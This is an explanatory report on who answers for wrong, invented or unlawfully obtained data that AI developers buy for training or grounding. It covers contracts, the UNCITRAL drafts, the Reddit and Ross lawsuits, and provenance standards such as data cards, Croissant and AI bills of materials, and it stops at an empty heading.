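# Provenance duties for data bought to train or ground AI systems

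## How AI developers buy data and what can be wrong with it

Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors supplying Google with expert training material for the data-labelling company Scale AI submitted large amounts of gibberish, wrong information and GPT-written text. Landymore recounts this in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, citing internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained. Scale says it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery.

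Purchased data is data obtained for payment, whether by sale, licence, subscription or commission. Its provenance is where it came from, who handled it and what they did to it. AI developers buy data to train models, and the companies that deploy those models buy data for their systems to look up while answering. Some of this data has turned out to be wrong, invented, unlawfully obtained or altered, and it is often unclear who should have known about the problem and who should pay for it.

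Demand for paid data is growing because free data is running short. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes a limit of around 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public internet text. Developers still use mostly public material for the bulk of training, but they pay premium prices for smaller, carefully chosen datasets to use near the end.

### What developers pay for

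Outsiders know most about purchases of licensed archives. A publisher, an image library or a record label keeps ownership of its collection and sells access to it, usually to several buyers at once. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, from May 2024, is worth more than $250 million over five years and is unusual in being exclusive. Prices per item vary enormously. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Microsoft paid $5,000 for each non-fiction title it licensed from HarperCollins, with half going to the author. They also report a price of two to four cents for each of some 200 million pictures from the image library Freepik. Unlike most other data vendors, the seller of an archive generally knows who made its contents.

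Data brokers sell records about people with whom they have no direct relationship. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that brokers combine public records, phone locations and the traces people leave in apps and on websites into individual profiles, and that a broker can offer more than 10,000 types of data. Buyers can approach a broker directly or use a marketplace such as Datarade. LexisNexis sells both directly and through the marketplace of the software company Snowflake. It now also markets data for AI training, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026).

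Developers also pay for data made to order. Mercor, a company that connects AI laboratories with specialists who write examples and judge models' answers, had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo describes other suppliers that build imitations of programs such as Salesforce and Excel to produce training data. She adds that some laboratories, including Anthropic, have tried many such firms. The weak point is the worker, whom the developer never meets. A former manager on the Scale project told Inc. that clients asked for people with particular degrees but nobody verified the degrees.

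AI developers also buy scraped data from companies that run programs to copy web pages at scale. One of these companies, Grass, pays people for their idle internet bandwidth, scrapes public websites through those home connections, and sells the cleaned text to AI companies.

A live feed differs from all of these because the buyer pays for continuing access and the contents keep changing. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for a feed of users' posts, which it can use for search as well as training. Amazon pays the New York Times $20–25 million a year, partly so that its assistant Alexa can summarise current articles. A buyer who inspects a sample at signing therefore sees almost none of the content the system will later use.

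### The path of one record

In its lawsuit against Perplexity AI, which runs a search-based answer engine, and three scraping companies, Reddit gives an unusually complete account of how a record moves, though the whole account is allegation.

When someone posts on Reddit, the company can see the account, the time, and any later edit or deletion. Google collects the post along with pages from the rest of the web and shows a snippet of it, with a link, in its search results. SerpApi, one of the three scraping companies, sells a tool for harvesting those results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes how the tool allegedly gets past SearchGuard, Google's barrier against automated access, by using proxy servers and imitating human behaviour. Perplexity then allegedly extracts the Reddit snippets and puts them into the database its engine uses to answer questions. Reddit (2025)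 says the three scrapers opened almost three billion results pages with Reddit content in two weeks of July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reports the allegation that Perplexity was buying from at least one of the scrapers.

Information about a post is lost at particular steps on this path. Google's results page shows only a fragment of the post, without its edit history, and a copied snippet doesn't show whether the author later deleted the post. The terms of use are lost at the scraper, because Google had a licence from Reddit and the scraper did not. The site's name, however, is kept throughout. Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies* reports that Perplexity kept citing Reddit in its answers after saying that it did not use Reddit data. Readers of those answers could see that the text came from Reddit,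 but not who had passed it on or with what permission.

Reddit had to run an experiment to trace how its content reached Perplexity. It created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and within a few hours Perplexity's engine could reproduce the content. This is good evidence that the text passed through Google's results, but weaker evidence about which company took it from there. Reddit leaves that open in its complaint, where it blames Perplexity "and/or its co-defendants".

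A broker's profile loses more of its provenance, because brokers mix facts they have collected with inferences they have drawn, such as a guess that someone will soon take up a hobby. A buyer who receives one merged row may be unable to tell the facts from the inferences. Wrong information also spreads quickly among brokers and persists long after someone detects it, according to Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data*. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) observe in *FALC* that datasets often contain metadata that would establish their source, but developers do not use it in training. An investigator who wants to know where a model's data came from therefore has to find the original files.

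### Four questions about a record

Complaints about bad data conflate four questions. Truth is whether the record matches the world. Authenticity is whether it is the kind of data the seller claims and comes from the source the seller names. Lawfulness is whether each holder had the right to collect it and pass it on, and whether the buyer may use it as intended. Integrity is whether anyone has altered it since it was created.

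A sale of data can be improper even if the data is true, authentic and unaltered. In 2024 it emerged that General Motors had sold its customers' driving data, without their consent, to two brokers, who used it to build risk scores for car insurers. Some drivers then paid more for insurance or could not get it. General Motors settled with the US Federal Trade Commission and may not sell individual customers' data for five years.

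The Scale case is the reverse. An explanation that a contractor had a chatbot write may be entirely correct, but the developer paid for a specialist's reasoning and didn't get it. How often this happens seems to depend heavily on the seller. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study of bought survey answers. The study found text that a human probably had not written in fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific built the detector and paid for the study. Human sellers can also make up entire answers, as US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that the survey company Op4G had done.

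Proving where data came from does not prove that it is true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report from a named website. Cryptographic tools can guarantee that the report came from that site, but not that it is raining. Trust in the report's accuracy has to rest on the site's reputation.

Integrity matters most when someone intends harm. Poisoned data is data that an attacker has altered to change how an AI system behaves. The alteration can be a single line inserted into a genuine, properly licensed article whose facts are all correct. But alteration is not always a fault. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI asked contractors for actual files from past and current jobs and gave them a tool for removing confidential details. These files are authentic, but the contractors'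 right to hand them over is doubtful because an employer or client may own them. Removing confidential details also makes the files safer to share but less exact as copies.

A buyer can also lose permission to use data it bought lawfully. The legal publisher Fastcase licensed its archive to Alexi, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, then ended the licence and sued over Alexi's use of the material for a generative AI product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* quotes Alexi's reply that the agreement was never meant to exclude that use. The dispute is about what the licence allowed, not whether the archive was accurate.

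Buyers cannot fully check data before paying for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a verification paradox, in which nobody can judge the quality of data without examining it, but anyone who examines it can copy it. Sellers therefore show samples, which may not resemble the rest. Economists have long studied this problem in the used-car trade, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from "lemons" offer less for all of them, and sellers of good cars lose their reason to sell. Lawfulness is even harder to check, because a buyer cannot tell from reading a record whether the person it describes agreed to its sale.

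### Training and grounding

The effect of a bad record, and how hard it is to remove, depend on where the buyer uses it. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In training, software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later, developers use commissioned answers and ratings in a similar way to adjust the parameters towards responses that people wrote or preferred.

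Training on a false record makes small changes to the model's parameters. These combine with the changes from all the other data, so no parameter holds that record alone and there is nothing in the finished model to find and delete. To remove the record's influence completely, the developer has to take it out of the dataset and retrain from a point before the model was trained on it, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods try to suppress what the model learned, but they don't guarantee that nothing remains. One wrong record among trillions of words will often do no visible damage. Errors are more dangerous when there are many of the same kind, or when they are in small commissioned datasets, where each example has more influence.

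Grounding does not change the model's parameters. The deployer splits documents into passages and stores them in an index, a searchable database. For each question, software retrieves the passages that match it best and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If a passage proves false or unlawful, the deployer can delete it so that later searches won't find it. The index can also store each passage's source, which makes errors much easier to trace.

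Errors in grounding data are easier to repair than errors in training data, but a single bad passage that matches the question can determine the whole answer, with no mass of other data to dilute it. Deletion helps only once the deployer hears of the error, and only if the vendor's next delivery does not put the record back, so correction times depend on everyone along the chain. Some purchased data is used for both grounding and training. The posts that Google buys from Reddit can go into an index and into training, and deleting them from the index does not change a model that has already learned from them.

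### What outsiders can see of the market

Most transactions stay private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas chart 78 deals and describe 24 of them in detail, using company filings, announcements and press reports. Only seven of the 24 include payment to the people who made the material. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that the data broker market was worth more than $270 billion in 2024, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a projection of $462 billion by 2031. Both figures include sales to advertisers, insurers and all other customers, so they don't show how much AI developers spend.

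California's 2026 registry requires data brokers to state whether they sell to generative AI developers, and 32 say they do, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) reports that the registry lists more than 500 brokers, including General Motors and T-Mobile. The entries are based on brokers' own answers and give the category of buyer. Brokers have a poor record of self-reporting. When Gueorguieva and colleagues checked all 522 brokers then on the registry, only 9% had published everything the law required about the privacy requests they receive from consumers.

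A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the datasets "were purchased or licensed by the developer" (quoted by the Emerging Technology Observatory). OpenAI and Anthropic both complied, but neither identified a specific dataset, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Courts can demand more detail, though they do not always get it. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta, facing a copyright suit, disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and that the judge found the number hard to believe.

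The leading laboratories have not explicitly confirmed buying from data brokers, though Allen and colleagues mention several allegations and some preliminary evidence that they do. The 32 Californian brokers are not proof of this, because "generative AI developer" covers many other companies. Outsiders' questions may also be too coarse to reveal such purchases. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, uses a list of acquisition methods that includes licensing from external parties and paying people to create data, but has no separate entry for brokers.

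Buyers of AI systems can also be left without information about where the data came from. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) collects AI vendors' answers to questions about their training data. One vendor, which supplies software that detects objects in city streets, replied that it had used "both in-house and commercial datasets", collected legally and by proprietary methods. Whoever deploys that software cannot ask any of the four questions about a particular dataset, because the vendor has not named one.

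There are four competing views on who should answer for bad purchased data. The contractual view leaves this to the buyer and seller, who can set out in their contract what the seller promises about the data and who bears the loss if the promise fails. The documentary view is that a written record of origin and handling should accompany the data, so that every later holder can read it. A third view is that anyone who sells records as fact owes a duty of accuracy, whatever the contract says. The fourth is that whoever puts data into a model or an index must check it first, since only the buyer knows what the system will do with it.

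## The view that the contract should settle who answers for bad data

On the contractual view, the buyer and the seller together hold most of the information anyone needs to judge the risk when they sign. The seller knows how it collected the data, and the buyer knows what it will do with it. Both are businesses, usually with lawyers, and they can put a price on that risk.

This view appeals mainly because it lets buyers choose different protection. A laboratory that wants a million forum posts for an experiment can take them without promises and pay less. A company that will answer doctors' questions from a bought drug database can pay more for a promise that the doses are right. A single legal duty would either make the laboratory pay for protection it doesn't need or leave the medical company with too little. The parties can also deal separately with truth, authenticity, lawfulness and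 integrity. For example, a scraping company can promise that it did not break through any barrier to copy pages, even though it cannot sensibly promise that the pages are true.

Promises also help with the lemons problem. A promise to pay if the data is bad costs a seller little if the data is good and a lot if it isn't, so willingness to make the promise is some evidence of quality. A promise is also easier to enforce than a duty to take care, because the buyer has to prove only that the promised fact was false, not that the seller was careless.

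### What the clauses do

Few paid data licences are public, but model rules and open licences contain the same kinds of clause. The fullest recent text is the *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts trade law for countries to adopt.

A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact about the data is true. UNCITRAL's draft requires the data to be of the "quantity, quality and description" that the parties agreed, and the relevant characteristics include authenticity, integrity, completeness and accuracy. A warranty of origin is usually the easiest to test. If Scale AI had promised a client that every example came from a person with a particular degree, the client could have asked for the diplomas. Accuracy is harder to promise for a large collection. A seller who will not vouch for every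 record may still agree to a maximum error rate, for example that no more than 2% of a random sample will fail to match the original documents.

Warranties of lawful collection are hard for many sellers to give because they got the data from someone else. A broker that bought records from another broker can only repeat what it was told, so it will want to promise lawfulness "to the seller's knowledge". UNCITRAL's draft has a similar qualifier. The data must be free of third-party claims that would impede its use, but only those of which the provider "knew or could not have been unaware" when the parties made the contract. An earlier version obliged the provider to ensure that the buyer was entitled to use the data, and the drafting group heard that this might be too heavy a burden.

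A warranty limited to what the seller knows leaves the buyer with the risk of every defect the seller hasn't discovered. It also rewards the seller for asking its own suppliers few questions. Buyers can limit the damage by defining knowledge as what the seller would have learned from reasonable inquiry, which turns the clause into a duty to investigate.

A contract can use a disclaimer to exclude promises about the data. The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which many publishers of free datasets use, offers material "as-is and as-available" and expressly excludes warranties of accuracy and non-infringement. Users don't pay for data under that licence, so they have little ground for complaint. Sellers of paid data can use the same words. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most US sales law, "as is" is normally enough to exclude promises the law would otherwise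 imply. It does not normally cancel a specific promise in the same contract, so a buyer can accept a dataset "as is" for accuracy and still hold the seller to a warranty of origin.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from a stated kind of claim. Unlike a warranty, which compensates the buyer for data that is not as promised, an indemnity applies when an outsider sues, and it often covers legal bills as they arrive. Sellers commonly exclude claims that arise from the buyer's changes to the data or its combination with other material. These exclusions matter a great deal in AI because a rights holder may be complaining about exactly such uses, namely the training or the model's output. An indemnity is also worth no more than the seller's assets. If an employer sued over work files that an OpenAI contractor had uploaded, the contractor could not realistically pay.

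Liability caps limit the total that one party can owe the other, often to the fees paid under the contract. Parties sometimes set a higher cap, or none, for indemnities. Courts are generally unwilling to enforce a cap to protect a seller that lied, but the cap holds if invented data entered the dataset without the seller's knowledge.

Audit rights let the buyer inspect the seller's records or test a sample against its sources. They fail if the seller has promised confidentiality to its own suppliers. Surgisphere, which supplied the hospital data behind two retracted Covid-19 papers, gave that reason for refusing an audit in 2020. A careful buyer therefore requires the seller to obtain inspection rights from its suppliers.

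Inspecting the data before signing carries a legal risk for the buyer. Under a provision that UNCITRAL's drafters have bracketed for further discussion, the seller is not liable for a defect that the buyer "knew or could not have been unaware of" when it made the contract. A buyer that inspects the data, notices something odd and signs anyway may therefore have a weaker claim than one that did not inspect it. The buyer can avoid this with a clause stating that its checks do not reduce the seller's warranties.

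Finally, the seller can promise to tell the buyer when it learns that records are wrong or that a source has withdrawn permission, and to deliver replacements. UNCITRAL's secretariat thinks a seller might easily cure defective data by updating or resupplying it. That works for an index but not for a trained model, so a buyer of training data needs a separate promise about the cost of retraining. According to ICLRC's *70th session of UNCITRAL Working Group IV*, an observer's account of the March 2026 talks, delegates agreed that the draft's duty of notice should cover only breaches of confidentiality. Under that rule, a seller that discovered invented records would have no duty to report them, so buyers have to write the notice clause themselves.

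### What a cap does to the loss

Suppose a developer buys a dataset for $400,000 under a contract that limits the seller's liability to the fee. After training, the developer learns that the seller had no right to much of the material. It spends $2.2 million on retraining, $500,000 on settling with the owners and $300,000 on refunds to its own customers. Even if the seller admits fault, it pays only $400,000 of the $3 million loss, and the developer bears the other $2.6 million.

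| Terms | Seller pays | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|
| All liability capped at the fee | $400,000 | $2.6 million |
| Capped at the fee, with an uncapped indemnity for the owners' claims | $900,000 | $2.1 million |
| No cap, and the seller can pay | $3 million | nothing |
| No cap, but the seller has only $600,000 | $600,000 | $2.4 million |

Defenders of the contractual view would reply that the buyer got a lower price in exchange for the cap. Suppose both sides think there is a 5% chance of this loss. The buyer's share of the expected loss is then 5% of $2.6 million, or $130,000. A seller that took on the whole risk would want roughly that much more for the data, so the buyer can pay $530,000 with full cover or $400,000 with the cap. A large developer that buys from dozens of vendors may sensibly prefer to save the money and absorb the occasional loss.

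The cap also weakens the seller's reason to check the data. Suppose a $50,000 investigation of the sources would reduce the risk from 5% to 1%. It would be worth doing, because it would save $120,000 in expected losses. But the capped seller would save only 4% of $400,000, or $16,000, and will not pay for it. The buyer would save the other $104,000, so it could pay for the investigation and still gain. The contract can therefore get a worthwhile investigation done, provided the buyer can tell that the seller did the work and both sides can estimate the risk. Both conditions are doubtful. Used-car dealers can estimate risk from long records of breakdowns, but data buyers have no comparable figures for how often datasets turn out to be unlawful or invented.

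### When the contract is silent

When a contract doesn't address a problem, the law supplies default rules, and these work badly for data. *UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts*, by the Austrian law firm E+H, places data contracts somewhere between licence, sale, access and service. The classification matters because sales law gives buyers strong implied promises. Under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant implicitly promises that goods are of ordinary quality and that no third person has a rightful infringement claim over them.

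Article 2 covers "goods", which means movable things. US courts have often extended it to software, but a licence to download records or query a feed is less like a sale of goods. Even if a court applied Article 2 by analogy, a buyer of commissioned data could be worse off, because a buyer who supplies specifications must protect the seller against infringement claims that result from following them. A developer that told a vendor exactly what kind of examples to write might have to indemnify the vendor.

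The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, adopted only in Virginia and Maryland, fits data contracts more closely. Under it, a merchant in a special relationship of reliance with its customer implicitly promises that it has not introduced inaccuracies by failing to take reasonable care. The merchant can disclaim this promise, which does not cover published content.

Outside contract law, a buyer can sue for negligent misrepresentation. The rule is usually stated as in section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US common law that many state courts follow. Someone who supplies false information in the course of business, for others to use in their transactions, is liable for their financial losses if they justifiably relied on it and the supplier did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. The rule protects only a limited group whom the supplier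 meant to guide, or knew the recipient meant to guide. A broker that sells a file to an AI developer may therefore not be liable under section 552 to the thousands of businesses that later rely on the developer's system.

Even a direct buyer cannot recover under the Restatement if it was careless in relying on the information, and a contract clause in which the buyer agrees that it did not rely on the seller's statements can defeat the claim. Many courts also do not let a business sue in negligence for a purely financial loss that its contract already allocates. Section 552 therefore probably would not let the developer in the invented example recover more than the cap.

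Several bodies have tried to write better defaults. The American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, private bodies of judges, lawyers and academics, finished their Principles for a Data Economy in 2021. The Principles set different default terms for different types of transaction. UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (2026) describes the four main types: transfer of data, simple access to it, use of a source such as a sensor, and mere authorisation to access it. The duties are lightest for authorisation, because a supplier with a passive role and no real influence on the deal cannot reasonably take responsibility for the data. The Principles are not binding, but they matter as a source for courts and legislators, and UNCITRAL's negotiators have drawn on them directly.

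UNCITRAL's draft would give buyers a useful starting point. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the data must have the characteristics a buyer could reasonably expect, match any sample, and suit any particular purpose the buyer expressly disclosed. The purpose requirement does not apply if the buyer did not rely, or could not reasonably have relied, on the provider's skill. The provider must also hand over the information needed to access the data, which the secretariat presumes includes documents showing third-party consent. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the buyer may use the data for any lawful purpose without a time limit. A rule like that would have given Alexi a better opening position in its licence dispute with Fastcase.

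The weak point is remedies. The draft leaves the consequences of bad data to existing law, and at the March 2026 session delegates were still trying to work out what those consequences should be. ICLRC explains that this is difficult because the usual contract remedies, such as returning the goods, have no obvious equivalent for data, which the seller still has after handing it over.

It is also unclear whether the rules would cover ordinary AI licensing deals. At informal talks in June 2026, participants considered a news publisher that lets a software company use its articles to develop a model. One suggestion was that this is not a "provision" of data, and so falls outside the rules. The publisher might then owe none of the implied promises.

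The draft is not yet law anywhere. According to UNCITRAL, the commission did not finalise it at its annual session, which ended on 10 July 2026. The secretariat prepared a further revision for a working session in Vienna from 5 to 9 October. Once the commission adopts a final text, each country will still have to enact it.

The EU has gone further, but mostly with optional terms. Data contracts there fall under general contract law, which the European Commission acknowledges does not address questions specific to data. The European Law Institute's *Response to the European Commission’s Public Consultation on Data Act* (2021) set out both optional model terms and default rules as possible solutions. The EU chose model terms, which the Commission published on 29 October 2026 in its *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*. The set for voluntary sharing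 of any kind of data is the closest to a data purchase, and businesses may use, change or ignore it.

One part of the EU's Data Act is binding. Under Article 13, an unfair term about data access, liability or remedies has no effect if one business imposed it on another. A seller cannot impose a term that excludes its liability for gross negligence or gives it the sole right to decide whether the data conforms to the contract. The law presumes a term is unfair if it inappropriately limits remedies or liability. Keenan and Keaveny note that these rules apply to contracts concluded after 12 September 2025, and that some long-running older contracts must comply by 2027.

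A small company that tried and failed to negotiate the $400,000 cap in the example could use this rule to challenge it. The rule would not help a large developer that negotiated its own terms. Defenders of the contractual view would be content with that result, since their argument is about parties who can bargain.

### Claims by people outside the contract

The harder cases involve people who never signed the contract. UNCITRAL's draft states the general principle that an agreement between provider and recipient "does not affect the rights of any person that is not a party". The seller and buyer can therefore decide which of them pays an outsider, but not whether the outsider has a claim. Two US lawsuits show how much this principle leaves unsettled.

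Ross Intelligence was a start-up whose search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It wanted to train on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, but Westlaw refused it a licence because Ross was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. Ross then commissioned training material from another company, LegalEase Solutions.

According to the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To produce the questions quickly, LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, used Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors place above each opinion. Ross converted the memos into machine-readable form and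 trained on them. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) points out that Ross's users never saw a headnote, because the search results contained only the text of opinions.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020 for copyright infringement and for interfering with a contract. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused to decide the copyright questions without a trial, but he changed his mind in 2025. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed his ruling. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross had used them for a very similar purpose in a product meant to compete with Westlaw.

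Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to an expression when its idea can be expressed in very few ways. The ruling is also limited authority on who answers for a vendor. The Third Circuit noted that Ross did not dispute on appeal that the acts of LegalEase and Morae Global were attributable to it, so the court treated the vendor's copying as Ross's own without deciding when a buyer should bear that responsibility. An innocent buyer would still be exposed to liability, because US copyright law does not require proof that an infringer knew it was infringing.

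On the contractual view, Ross should have protected itself. It could have required LegalEase to promise that the memos contained no Westlaw text and to indemnify Ross, and it could have checked a few hundred memos against the headnotes. If LegalEase broke its promise, it would then bear the cost of its copying.

An indemnity works only if the buyer did not know what the vendor was doing. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross acted in bad faith by going through LegalEase after the refusal, and an indemnity would be unlikely to cover a buyer that had planned the infringement. The indemnity would also have had to pay while the case was still going, because the lawsuit was expensive and Ross shut down in 2021, five years before the appeal ruling.

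When Perplexity asked the court to dismiss Reddit's suit over scraped search results, it raised a different defence, that a company which merely buys data is not responsible for how its vendor got it. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports Perplexity's argument that the law against breaking through digital barriers does not make indirect participants liable, and that buying scraped data breaks no law.

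On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in the federal court in Manhattan, allowed most of the case to continue. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits both supplying tools for getting past access controls and using them. Loeb & Loeb explain that the judge found it plausible that SerpApi did both, and that Perplexity used the tools directly because it allegedly set the search parameters and ran the queries itself. He rejected the argument that Google's barrier controls nothing because people can read the same pages freely, finding it enough that the barrier distinguishes people from automated programs.

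Perplexity is at risk because it allegedly operated the tool, so a buyer that only received a finished file may have a defence. But the judge also allowed a claim that the two companies had conspired, based on their alleged agreement to get past the barrier. The contractual view relies on the deal between buyer and vendor to settle responsibility, and in that claim the deal is part of the alleged wrong. The judge dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because federal copyright law displaces them. He also dismissed one other claim against SerpApi.

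The ruling addresses only what Reddit alleged and doesn't establish what happened. The case continues. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that Perplexity gave up trying to hire Proskauer after Reddit objected over the firm's earlier work for Reddit.

A parallel case gives the contractual view some support. Google had also sued SerpApi over the same barrier, and a California judge dismissed its complaint in July 2026. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly alleged that its barrier operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose content appeared in the results. Google may refile. Reddit succeeded where Google failed partly because it described specific licence terms, including restrictions on use and a requirement to protect the content. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention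 decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advises companies to document who may access their data and who may defend it. On this reading, well-drafted contracts protect the companies that hold them even against outsiders who never signed.

Critics of the lawsuits have the same concern. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that none of the companies Reddit sued was a party to its deal with Google. If he is right, two companies have used a private agreement to restrict everyone else's access to public pages.

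Contracts give the least protection to the people the records describe. Judge Engelmayer gave weight to Reddit's post-deletion feature, which lets people speak frankly about subjects such as addiction or fertility, and which the scraping allegedly bypassed. Reddit could sue over this because it had a business to protect. A user who deleted a post has no contract with SerpApi or Perplexity, and the drivers whose data General Motors sold had none with the brokers who scored them.

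Defenders of the contractual view can argue that privacy law, copyright law or statutes that impose duties of accuracy should protect people harmed by bad data, and that contracts should then decide which company pays. This division is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original claim, because the contract no longer settles who answers to the injured person. It also works only for losses that money can repair. An indemnity can reimburse a developer for a settlement, but if a court orders the developer to stop using a model, the seller cannot comply in its place.

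A warranty is also poor evidence when someone outside the contract sues the buyer. Leshchenko (2026) observes in *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation* that plaintiffs now focus on where a dataset came from, how it was assembled and what records prove the chain of custody. A buyer with only the seller's warranty can claim against the seller but cannot show the court where the data came from.

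## The view that a written record should travel with the data

Supporters of the documentary view think a buyer needs to know where data came from before deciding whether to use it and what to pay. A warranty settles who will pay if the data turns out to be bad, but they think this comes too late. They treat a dataset's history as part of the product, so in their view a seller who delivers only the files has delivered something incomplete.

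One argument for this view is that a company can note the source, date and terms of use of data at almost no expense when it collects the data. Anyone who wants those facts later has to reconstruct them, as Reddit did when it planted a test post to learn how its users' writing reached Perplexity. A written record can also help people whom the contract does not protect. If a broker resells a file, the second buyer usually cannot enforce the original seller's promises, but it can read a record that came with the file.

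Lisa Bobbit, an engineer at Cisco, co-chairs a committee writing one such standard. She argues in the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that records would help buyers judge the quality of a vendor's data and avoid paying twice for the same material.

### From datasheets to machine-readable records

The idea came to AI research from electronics, where manufacturers supply components with a sheet describing their operating limits and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018 and published in final form in 2021, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for data. A dataset's creators answer questions in prose about its whole life, from who created it and why to who will correct its errors. Gebru and colleagues hoped that answering the questions would make creators think about their choices, so they did not want to automate the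 process.

In *Data Cards* (2022), Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson, then at Google, described the data card, a structured document that states a dataset's origin, contents, processing, limits and intended uses. Because an engineer needs more detail than a manager, each card begins with a short overview and lets readers go deeper into each topic.

A developer that combines hundreds of datasets cannot have someone read a prose record for each one, and software cannot reliably tell from prose whether a licence allows commercial use. Later projects therefore turned the questions into fixed fields that programs can read, known as metadata.

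The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, produced one set of fields for such a record with 19 firms, including IBM, Walmart and Pfizer. The set covers eight areas: source, lineage (what has happened to the data since), legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. In March 2025 the standards organisation OASIS (2025) announced a committee to turn the Alliance's version 1.0.0 into a formal standard. According to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026), the committee's first public draft is dated 7 May 2026 and was open for comment until 12 June. Companies can try this draft specification but need not follow it.

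The best evidence that the Alliance's fields save work comes from IBM, which helped to write them. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial in which IBM's dataset developers and researchers filled in the fields for several kinds of data, including data licensed from third parties, and its AI ethics staff checked the entries. IBM found that it cleared datasets for use more quickly, but it gives no figures. It also changed its technology and procedures at the same time, so the trial doesn't show how much the fields contributed.

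Croissant, the most widely used format, comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. *Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a layer of metadata that sits on top of a dataset without changing the data's format. Version 1.1, published on 29 January 2026 and set out in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), can link a dataset, a file or even a single value to its source, to the processing that produced it and to the person or program responsible. A broker could use these links to show that a customer's age came from a public record and that the customer's interest in sailing was a guess.

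Version 1.1 can also express terms of use in a standard code, so a buyer's software can check whether a planned use is allowed. The check works only if the buyer runs it and the seller entered the terms correctly.

A valid Croissant file need not state where a dataset's contents came from, though it must give the dataset's name, description, licence, web address, creator and publication date, and list its files. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but this count does not show how many of them record their provenance. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI datasets, generate much of the metadata automatically from the files. Software can read column names and file sizes that way, but it cannot work out who consented to what. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates Croissant files and includes information on responsible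 use only when the user supplies it.

Bills of materials come from software security, where companies list a program's components so that they can find every affected product when one component proves faulty. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has covered models and datasets since version 1.5 in 2023 and reached version 1.7 in October 2025. SPDX added sections for AI systems and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024, which was followed by a minor update, 3.0.1.

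For purchased data, these lists are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a vendor admits that a dataset contains stolen material, a company with good bills of materials can use them to find every model it trained on that dataset. But a bill usually names the dataset as a single component, so it doesn't help if the bad material entered the vendor's product from a source further back.

### A data card for an invented purchase

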